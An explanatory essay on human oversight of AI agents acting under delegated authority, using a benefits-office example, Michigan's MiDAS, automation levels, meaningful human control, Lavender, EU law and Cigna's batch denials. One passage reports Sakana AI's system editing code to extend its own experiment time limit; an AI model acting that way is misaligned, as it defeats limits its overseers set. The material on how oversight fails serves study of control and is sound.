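# Human deliberation and oversight when AI systems act under delegated authority

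## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

Human oversight of AI agents means supervising software that acts on someone's behalf so that people can prevent, stop or correct its mistakes. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as files, accounts, payments or messages. A scoring program or a simple chatbot produces an answer and leaves the rest to its user. An agent can finish the task itself, so a person no longer reads the answer and decides what to do with it unless somebody builds that step back in. Engineers have worked on versions of this problem since at least the 1970s, for undersea vehicles, aircraft and ships. It now also arises in offices and laboratories that use agents built on language models.

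### The benefits office

Suppose a benefits office pays a monthly allowance to people on low incomes, and runs software that compares the income claimants declare with what their employers report. One claimant's employer has entered three months of back pay as one month's wages. The software finds the mismatch and recommends suspending her payment.

In the first arrangement, the recommendation goes to a caseworker, and nothing happens to the claimant until he acts. He has to judge whether the mismatch is real, which may mean opening the payslip and noticing the back pay. He then has to choose a response, which could be a phone call. If he suspends the payment, he has to write to her with a reason, which is hard to do without having one. Recovering money already paid takes a further decision, perhaps by a colleague, about whether there was an overpayment, how large it was, and how fast she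 can repay it. The error could surface at any of these steps, so nobody has to be unusually careful for it to be caught.

In the second arrangement, the office has authorized an agent to suspend payments, notify claimants and start recovery. The agent finds the same mismatch, stops the allowance, sends the letter and records the debt, perhaps within a minute, and nobody has to open the payslip. When the office granted this authority months earlier, someone considered suspensions for claimants in general but knew nothing about this claimant. The next person with a reason to look at the case is the claimant herself, when her money doesn't arrive.

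Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for closer review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department promises that a member of staff will always decide the cases the model selects.

Michigan came close to the second arrangement more than a decade ago with MiDAS, the system its unemployment agency used to find fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described a process that began with an automated flag and an automated questionnaire, followed by a determination by "logic trees", an automated notice of fraud and automated collection, which included intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. Staff could have performed any stage except generating the questionnaire, but they mostly did not. Undark's *Government's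 Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the questionnaires went to an online mailbox that people may have had no reason to check, with ten days to reply, and that the agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 ran from start to finish without human review. The system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to the University of Michigan (2024), and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement with some 3,000 of them. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not pay what MiDAS claimed they owed.

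An AI system's advice has consequences too. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the British trial, found that only 21 per cent of such reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five put a claimant through an investigation over a correct payment. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a system is advising or acting. Michigan's health department now uses an AI tool to review food-assistance payments before issuing them, and its chief operating officer told a state senate subcommittee that the department had done 17,500 of these reviews in three months. Michigan Public reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch then had to request records to learn what role the tool plays and what stops it from withholding correct payments.

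### Handing over an action, handing over discretion

Delegated authority is permission, given in advance, for an agent to take certain actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. In the example, the principal is the office. The caseworker may only watch the agent, and the claimant, who bears the results, never authorised anything. These terms come from the study of organisations. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describes delegation as a bargain in which the principal gains expertise or attention it lacks and gives up some direct control, within set limits and with the power to take the authority back.

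How much the principal gives up depends on what it delegates. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* distinguishes delegating an action (performing a task) from delegating discretion (judging what procedure to follow). An office that tells an agent to suspend every payment on a list has delegated an action. If the office instead tells the agent to reduce overpayments, it has also delegated discretion, because the agent must decide what counts as an overpayment, which records to trust, whether to send notice before suspending a payment, and what to do when an employer's database is offline.

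MiDAS belongs with the first kind of instruction. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed branches laid out beforehand. Its record is therefore evidence about removing people from a chain of actions, but provides little evidence about discretion. The imaginary pensioner in Mail & Guardian's *Digital ID and AI agents must never make South Africans invisible* (2026) illustrates discretion better. An agent told to reduce duplicate claims might change his identity status, send his details to a private verification company, or close his file before anyone investigates, and nobody at the agency would have chosen any of these steps.

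Sakana AI built a system to automate scientific work and limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap.

New Zealand has tried to let automated systems act on welfare cases while leaving discretionary decisions to staff. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that a 2026 law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions and with safeguards. The New Zealand Government (2026) defines an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement. The ministry describes a narrower use, limited to simple rules-based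 decisions that need no staff discretion and use no generative AI, but these include stopping a benefit. A notice in the New Zealand Gazette (2026) put one such system into force on 1 July 2026, for the compulsory reviews of two benefits for children whose parents cannot support them. The quoted power is broader than the use the ministry describes, so the limits on automation seem to depend at least partly on the ministry's own policy.

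Other agencies are considering full AI agents. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, said in June 2026 that agents were ready for the agency's work, provided they came with governance and constant testing. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* reports that he set this condition because an agent "can do things that you may not expect".

### Four points at which a person can still deliberate

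People can exercise judgement at four points in delegation: when the principal grants authority, when someone sees the plan, before a single action, and afterwards. Passi and Singh mark the same four points in their diagram of how an agent turns a goal into a result.

The office can rule out a whole class of harm when it grants authority. An agent without the power to start recovery cannot start it, even if it misreads a case and nobody is watching. Mail & Guardian proposes a documented "authority budget" for every public-service agent, listing the records it may read, the changes it may propose, the companies that may receive information and the decisions that need an official's approval. Controls outside the agent would enforce the list, so access to a database would never give an agent the authority to suspend a grant. But nobody can look at individual cases at this stage. A standing permission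 is a rule that lets an agent take a whole class of actions without asking again. It covers the claimant with the back pay along with everyone else, whether or not the person who wrote it foresaw her situation.

In plan approval, a person decides on an agent's whole plan before the agent carries out any of it, which catches a bad approach early. A supervisor who reads that the agent will suspend first and contact employers second can reverse the order for every case in the batch. But plans change as the agent runs into errors and missing data. If an employer does not answer, the agent may fall back on a commercial credit file, a step the supervisor did not see when approving the plan.

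Only an approval prompt, which halts an agent until a person allows or refuses a specific action, requires someone to review this claimant's suspension before it takes effect. If the reviewer (the person whose job is to approve, monitor or check the agent's actions) opens the payslip, he can catch the error and refuse the suspension. If the screen shows only "income mismatch, suspend?", he has no basis for disagreeing. Prompts also present a course of action one step at a time, so sharing a record, changing a status and closing a file can each look harmless to someone who approves them an hour apart. No prompt appears for an action the agent never considered, such as a phone call. A reviewer can instead watch the agent work and interrupt it, but as Passi and Singh observe, a pause button helps only a person who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

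Review after the fact comes too late to prevent harm in the case at hand, though it may prevent the same error in many later ones. An auditor who finds forty suspensions of claimants with back pay sees a pattern that a reviewer of single cases could easily miss. The office can then change the rule and return the money, but it cannot restore a flat that a claimant lost in the meantime.

Such a review also depends on records that a person can follow. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They also describe a biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. The researchers had to retrace its steps to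 discover that it had used one fly's data to stand in for the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to average.

### From approval to veto

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person and a computer can share remote control of an underwater vehicle. Their ten levels of automation became the standard scale, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The middle column below follows the American Bureau of Shipping's version in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). The right-hand column applies the scale to the benefits office.

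| Level | The computer | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance | The caseworker compares records by hand |
| 2 | offers a complete set of options | Software lists every possible response to a mismatch |
| 3 | narrows the options to a few | Software lists three: call, write, suspend |
| 4 | suggests one | Software recommends suspension |
| 5 | acts if the person approves | The agent suspends once the caseworker clicks "approve" |
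| 6 | allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent suspends at 5 p.m. unless the caseworker objects |
| 7 | acts, then informs the person | The agent suspends and sends the caseworker a notice |
| 8 | informs the person only if asked | The caseworker learns of the suspension by looking it up |
| 9 | informs the person only if it so decides | The agent reports only the suspensions it classes as unusual |
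| 10 | decides everything and ignores the person | Nobody in the office has a say |

Levels 5 and 6 both let the caseworker stop a suspension, and both may use the same screen, but they differ in what happens if the caseworker does nothing. At level 5 the claimant's payments continue unless the caseworker approves the suspension, while at level 6 they stop unless the caseworker vetoes it. Specialists in aviation and process control call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

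Suppose the agent proposes 200 suspensions a day and the caseworker can examine 40 of them properly. At level 5, the other 160 wait, and his manager sees a growing queue and has to deal with it. At level 6, the other 160 take effect unread, and the manager sees no queue. The consequences of too little attention then fall on the claimants instead of the office, and claimants are less able to make the office notice. A click to approve also records the caseworker's name and the time, but if he doesn't respond at level 6, the record doesn't show whether he agreed or was away from his desk.

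A level 5 system, which needs a person's approval to act, can in practice become a level 6 system, which acts unless a person objects, without any change to the software. A caseworker who clears the queue by clicking "approve" 160 times effectively has only a veto, and he isn't using it. Which level is better depends on whether a wrong action or a delay would do more harm. Families without food, for example, would be better off if an agent sent emergency payments unless someone objected.

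Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the first arrangement, the office heavily automates the gathering and analysis, automates the choice only as far as a recommendation, and leaves the action to people. Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, uses much the same division. In its "human delegated" degree, the system gathers and analyses information and initiates the action, while a person keeps the authority to decide. In the next degree up, the system performs all four functions.

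Even with four stages, the scale ranks who has the final say over an action but leaves out how broad the task is. An agent that asks "may I suspend this payment?" and one that asks "may I deal with this case?" are both at level 5, yet the caseworker delegates far more by agreeing to the second request.

### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter set of terms describes the same range. A person is in the loop when the action waits for a human decision, as it does up to level 5. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in, as at level 6. A person is out of the loop when nobody can affect the action before it happens. Level 7 falls between on and out of the loop, because prompt notice may still allow the caseworker to reverse a suspension before the payment date.

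Organisations use terms such as "human in the loop" and "delegated" inconsistently. The American Bureau of Shipping applies "human in the loop" to levels 6 and 7, where the system either acts unless someone stops it or acts and then reports. A British code of practice for autonomous vessels, also in the National Academies volume, uses "delegated" for a vessel that announces its intention and proceeds unless the operator objects in time, whereas Bureau Veritas uses the word for a system whose decisions a person must confirm.

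Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace part of the confusion over the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions that have merged. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In debates on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning, the human gives feedback that improves the model. An office that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these. Asking what happens to the claimant if that human does nothing is more informative.

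A person can also be "out of the loop" psychologically. A caseworker may have the formal power to approve every suspension but have lost track of what the agent is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this danger in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation."

### How a reviewer's attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two errors, which psychologists have studied in experiments for decades. One is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The other is missing a problem the system failed to flag, as when someone sends a letter with "form" where "from" should be because the spellchecker underlined nothing. The caseworker in the benefits office makes the first error when he follows the software's recommendation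 to suspend the claimant with the back pay without checking it. He makes the second when no alert comes up and he overlooks a family the office is underpaying.

Complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well for a long time. A driver whose blind-spot light has never been wrong stops looking over her shoulder. This may cause no accident for years, but she will not be looking when the light fails. A reliable agent is hard to supervise because each correct suspension gives the caseworker a reason to check the next one less closely.

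Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts. Most web users know it from cookie notices, which they may read once or twice and then dismiss by reflex. It has little to do with trust. A caseworker who thinks poorly of the agent can still be clicking without reading by the 150th prompt of the day. Complacency, by contrast, requires a system with a good track record, while automation bias can affect someone on the first morning. Fewer prompts should therefore ease fatigue but may do nothing for a reviewer who believes whatever the screen shows.

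### Three views and five questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the benefits office should do. Some hold that a person must decide each consequential action. Others answer that human review works only if the organisations that build and use agents make it possible, and that an approval button alone is not enough. A third group would replace most approvals with limits set in advance. They disagree on five questions: whether people stop harmful actions when asked to approve them, whether better screens and forced pauses improve their judgement, whether software can take over the reviewer's job, whether long use of agents weakens or sharpens oversight, and who is answerable for a delegated action.

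## The view that a person must decide each consequential action

People who hold this view argue that before an AI agent takes a consequential action against someone, such as launching an airstrike, dismissing an employee or stopping a benefit, it should wait for a person who understands the case to decide. They accept software that gathers records, compares them and recommends suspending a benefit, but they would leave the decision to a caseworker even if the agent made fewer mistakes. Campaigners against autonomous weapons and lawyers who study automated decisions have developed the view most fully, which is why so many of its examples come from war, credit and welfare.

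### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Holders of this view want a person to decide before the agent acts when an office could not fully reverse a mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes weapons that would make life-and-death determinations, "a power previously reserved for humans". Welfare decisions are rarely that final, but a claimant can lose her home over one. This reasoning covers only part of an agent's work and does not apply to tasks such as sending appointment reminders.

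Another reason is what the office owes the claimant. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a US law review article, reports a worry among European lawyers that when a machine decides a serious matter, it reduces a person to her "data shadow", the image of her in records. The agent processes the claimant with the back pay as a mismatch between two numbers. A caseworker who phones her gives her a chance to correct that description before the office acts on it.

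A related argument is that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice must also be subject to the laws he applies. This is the conclusion of a review of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* on Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The caseworker could lose his job and be claiming the same allowance next year, which the agent could never do, however accurate it became.

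Some lawyers find this unpersuasive. Crootof and colleagues quote Tal Zarsky, who calls the starkest version "neo-Luddite". They separate a strong claim, that a human touch in itself makes a decision more humane, from a weaker one, that the human matters because of what he does, such as considering the circumstances or hearing an objection. The weaker claim is easier to defend but harder for an office to satisfy. A caseworker who clicks without reading might satisfy the strong claim, if anything could, but he plainly fails the weaker one. Dignity can also be a reason against waiting, for instance when a family needs an emergency payment today.

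Another argument for this view concerns blame. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports the UN's position that states and individuals stay responsible for autonomous weapons because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. An office can switch an agent off, but it cannot discipline the agent or call it before a tribunal.

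*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, takes the argument further. Under the law of war, commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and no formula fixes the point where one outweighs the other. Britain's Ministry of Defence had called such judgements difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 replied that they cannot be solved in that sense, and that the law has force because people who could break it choose to comply. A machine that could only comply would add nothing to that force, and nobody would want to field one that could break the law. The argument applies only partly to welfare. Much of a benefits rulebook is arithmetic, but deciding whether a claimant had a good excuse for a late form is closer to the commander's judgement.

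### The roles of the human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to do. They identify nine roles, and one person may fill more than one at a time. The right-hand column below applies each role to a caseworker who clicks "approve" without reading.

| Role | What the person contributes | Would an unread click supply it? |
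|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catches errors, fits a general rule to the case, counters bias | No |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | No |
| Justification | Gives reasons the affected person can accept or contest | In appearance only |
| Dignity | Treats the affected person as more than a record | No, unless mere presence counts |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | It supplies a name, but perhaps not a fair one |
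| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slows the system down | By a second or two |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence | Yes |
| Interface | Links the system to the people who use it | No |

Correction is the role most people have in mind. It includes adapting a system's output to a particular case as well as spotting wrong facts. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows her patient can adjust it.

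Michigan's fraud system, MiDAS, provides rare figures on how much human review corrects. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found an error rate of 93 per cent in the system's automated fraud findings, and 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. The comparison does not isolate the effect of review, because staff may have handled different kinds of case. It still suggests that reviewers caught many errors, but anyone who defends human review only as a way to correct errors must also account for the 44 per cent that remained wrong.

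A justification gives the claimant reasons to dispute. Crootof and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data affected their view far more. A human explanation has value only if the person understood the AI's recommendation, because otherwise they are making up a reason afterwards.

The argument from friction is that the slowness of human decisions can be a benefit. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could curb the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. In the benefits office, suppose a faulty rule is discovered after five working days. An agent that makes 200 suspensions a day will have suspended 1,000 claimants, while a caseworker who examines 40 cases a day will have suspended at most 200, even if he caught no errors. His slower pace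 also delays justified suspensions, and the office has to decide whether limiting the harm from faulty rules is worth that delay.

So a trial showing that the agent is more accurate than the caseworker would rebut the argument that a person is needed to correct errors, but not most of the other arguments. Crootof and colleagues say that a regulator may want a human in the loop regardless of performance, or even if performance suffers. They also suspect that many humans now in the loop are only stand-ins.

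### How "meaningful human control" began

The phrase "meaningful human control", which now expresses much of this view, came out of an argument about British drones. The British government had told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and said this could be legal. In April 2013, the advocacy group Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets a mission's parameters, so requiring "human control" alone ruled out almost nothing. It proposed "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements. The operator and planners must have information about the target area, why the system suggested the target, the mission's aim and the attack's likely effects. A person must take a positive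 action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, written for UN delegates in November 2013, gives an example that later writers kept repeating. A person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but controls nothing. The paper also describes a weapon already in use, the sensor-fused shell. A commander fires it over a chosen area, where its sensors search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches, which might be a tractor or a school bus. Heat is a "proxy indicator" for a military vehicle, as an income mismatch is for an overpayment. The claimant's back pay fits that proxy without being an overpayment, just as a school bus can match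 the heat signature without being a military vehicle.

Article 36 accepts that one attack may hit several objects without a person approving each one. A commander can keep control by restricting the area and time of the attack, provided both are small enough for her to know what else is there. Control is no longer meaningful once the weapon makes several attacks that each need separate thought. By that standard, the caseworker might approve thirty suspensions together if they all came from one employer whose payroll he had just examined, but he could not approve every mismatch for the coming year. Elsewhere, Article 36 defines the requirement as legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack".

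*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without the words "over individual attacks", so people could read it as control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. These are very different standards. Under the first, an army might claim control because it tested the weapon system before buying it, and a benefits office could make the same claim about its AI agent.

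### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to turn "meaningful human control" into something engineers could design for. They started from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors when somebody in the street needs help fails the first test, because he sees the reason to go out but cannot act on it. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but he fails the second test because the process is not his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as one part of the process by which people act, and apply both tests to the whole arrangement of people, software and screens.

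Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what someone would have believed had the facts been different. They illustrate the condition with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It seemed to do well until researchers discovered that it was relying on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

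For the benefits agent the test runs as follows.

1. State the reason for acting. The office may stop the allowance if a claimant's income has risen above the limit.
2. Give the agent a case where that is true. It suspends the payment, correctly.
3. Change the fact and keep the appearance, as in the case of the claimant with the back pay. Her income is steady, but the agent suspends her as well, so it has been following the mismatch between two records, as the program followed the snow.
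4. Change the reason. Suppose the office decides that families with small children must get a phone call before any suspension. If the agent goes on as before, it fails even when its facts are right.

The office would have to run steps 3 and 4 over a wide range of cases, because the condition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must choose a reasonable threshold of reliability. They leave open whose reasons count, so a system may track those of legislators or designers instead of the operator's. It may also track bad reasons, so an agent that carried out an office's wish to cut spending whatever the consequences could be under meaningful human control. They regard such control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

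Tracing means checking whether an outcome leads back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A standard example is a drunk driver who cannot control the car when he crashes. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. For an AI system, the person identified by tracing must have been able to understand what the system might do and to see that others could hold her to account for it.

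The claimant's suspension cannot properly be traced to the caseworker who approved it, because he saw only "income mismatch, suspend?" and doesn't know how the agent compares records. It could be traced to the manager who granted the agent its authority if she knew that employers sometimes enter back pay this way and had accepted responsibility for the consequences. The developer understands the code but may never have heard of back pay. If each of them had only part of the relevant knowledge and nobody could combine it, the suspension can't be traced to anyone and the condition fails, even though the log contains several names.

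Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check before the flight, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. The caseworker has a similar duty to notice that he cannot examine 200 cases a day, and to say so. The people who build and run the system must make such a check possible.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires an approval prompt. An agent that opened the payslip and recognised the back pay could meet both conditions without anyone reviewing the individual case, provided its manager understood the agent and answered for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast their approach with that of scholars such as Asaro, who insist on a human decision close in time to each attack. Someone who wants the caseworker to decide every suspension must therefore also argue that the claimant is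 owed a person's judgement on her own case, or that the office should go no faster than a person can think.

### Where weapons policy stands

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the circumstances, and a commander can exercise judgement when launching a weapon, so the directive does not require anyone to approve each target. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that the British government similarly considers systems unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". British campaigners welcomed this position but complained that the policy lacked detail.

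States have tried to write a common rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In early 2026 one delegation wanted a draft text to prohibit systems that do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. During a week of talks in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as a United Nations transcript shows. The report listed elements of a possible instrument but did not settle the instrument's legal status.

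The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states instead agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol under the new mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations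 in a General Assembly committee the month before.

General humanitarian law applies to these weapons in the meantime, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. No treaty specifies how much a person must know or do before a particular attack.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* that Israeli forces had used a system called Lavender to mark men in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told him that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval. According to the report, officers used the time mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that its databases only help analysts, and that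 analysts must examine each target independently.

Prompt Media classes Lavender as support for identifying targets and warns against confusing it with weapons that decide and strike by themselves. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might therefore not cover it, even though it raises the same concern about the human's role. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how involved people were in individual attacks, and in this case the two accounts conflict on that point.

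If Abraham's source was right, the officer took a positive action and left a name, which partly meets two of Article 36's requirements, but he lacked the information it also requires. Checking that a target is male also fails the tracking test, because a male civilian whom the system had marked by mistake would pass the same check. If analysts did examine every target independently, as the military says, the same click on the same screen could be the last step of a real decision, and an outsider who saw only the approvals could not tell the difference.

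How long a person has to decide matters less than what they can find out in that time. An officer can refuse in two seconds if the screen shows a school bus, but if it shows only a name and a score, looking at it for an hour won't tell him anything more. The caseworker could clear 200 suspensions in a little over an hour at 20 seconds each. If he examined 40 in an eight-hour day, he would have about twelve minutes for each, enough to open a payslip and make a call.

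### What the law asks for beyond a click

European data-protection law comes closest to giving individuals a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators do not accept a token review as a way around this restriction. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. But the article permits fully automated decisions where a contract requires them, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A government could therefore try to pass a law allowing an agent to suspend benefits.

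In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed a loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict whether people will repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. Although the bank had made the final decision, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone downstream who simply follows the score. The same reasoning might apply to a benefits office that bought risk scores from a contractor.

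The EU's AI Act instead regulates the conditions of oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An untrained clerk with no power to refuse would not satisfy Article 26, even if he approved every action. But neither article generally requires a person to approve each action, so an agent that acts unless a competent overseer objects might comply. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

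These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits.

Read literally, California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone might allow a dismissal once a manager has pressed a button. The ban would protect employees much better if a court asked what the manager had looked at and whether he was free to refuse, as European regulators do under Article 22. French administrative law, which Crootof and colleagues mention, is stricter. It requires officials to understand and explain the basis of an algorithm's recommendation, which would be hard for someone who had not read the file.

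### The human in name only

Critics of the view expect organisations to comply only on paper, and the rules can reward this. If involving a person lifts a prohibition, as in Article 22, an organisation gains by adding someone who does as little as possible. It may gain by removing people altogether when human involvement brings extra duties. Crootof and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency minimised human review of surveillance material, reasoning that examining it would not count as a "search" under the Constitution if no person was involved. Ben Green, a critic of oversight mandates, adds that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty system look legitimate.

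People who hold this view reply that this describes a breach of their standard. In the same year that Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", it rejected the idea that a person pressing a fire button was enough. Crootof and colleagues hold that a human can fairly bear responsibility only with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Outsiders can check much of that. An inspector could sit at the caseworker's desk and see whether the payslip is one click away or in another department's archive. She could compare the number of approvals with the hours worked, ask what happened to the last caseworker who refused a suspension, and add the back-pay case to the queue as a test to see whether anyone stops it. She could learn little from refusal rates alone, since a caseworker who never refuses may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading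 the cases.

This reply answers the charge that the standard is empty, but it does not show that people can meet it. The World Economic Forum article observes that regulation can guarantee that an overseer is able to intervene, but not that the overseer can still tell when to do so. A caseworker with twelve minutes, full access and a sympathetic manager may still believe whatever the agent recommends.

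Meeting the standard is also expensive. An office that wants 200 suspensions a day, with a real decision on each, would need five caseworkers where it now has one. If it will pay for only one, those who hold this view say it should make 40 suspensions a day and accept some overpayments.

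## The view that human review works only if builders and institutions make it possible

Proponents of a second view argue that a human reviewer can oversee an agent only with a system the reviewer can understand, a manageable number of cases and a reason to look for mistakes. They say only the developers who build agents and the deployers who use them can provide these conditions. So they are not surprised that a caseworker with time and full access may still believe the agent.

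Supporters of this view disagree about the remedy. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) would require government agencies to prove in advance that a system and its human oversight both work, and to abandon systems that fail. Passi and Singh want developers and deployers to build what reviewers lack. Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi, add that the work of supervising agents wears people down, so their attention and skill need protection too.

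### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, the insurer that managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". The denial letter was signed by one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal records that the same director denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

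Cigna calls the process PxDx. Software flagged claims for tests that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches, according to an extract from the investigation that Consumer Action (2023) republished. Former employees told Rucker and colleagues that the doctors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," said one former Cigna doctor, whose remark is repeated in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

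At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours to review. At the caseworker's twelve minutes each, they would take 60,000 hours, which would require about 170 doctors working full time for those two months. Warning the doctors about automation bias would not have given them enough time for reviews of that length.

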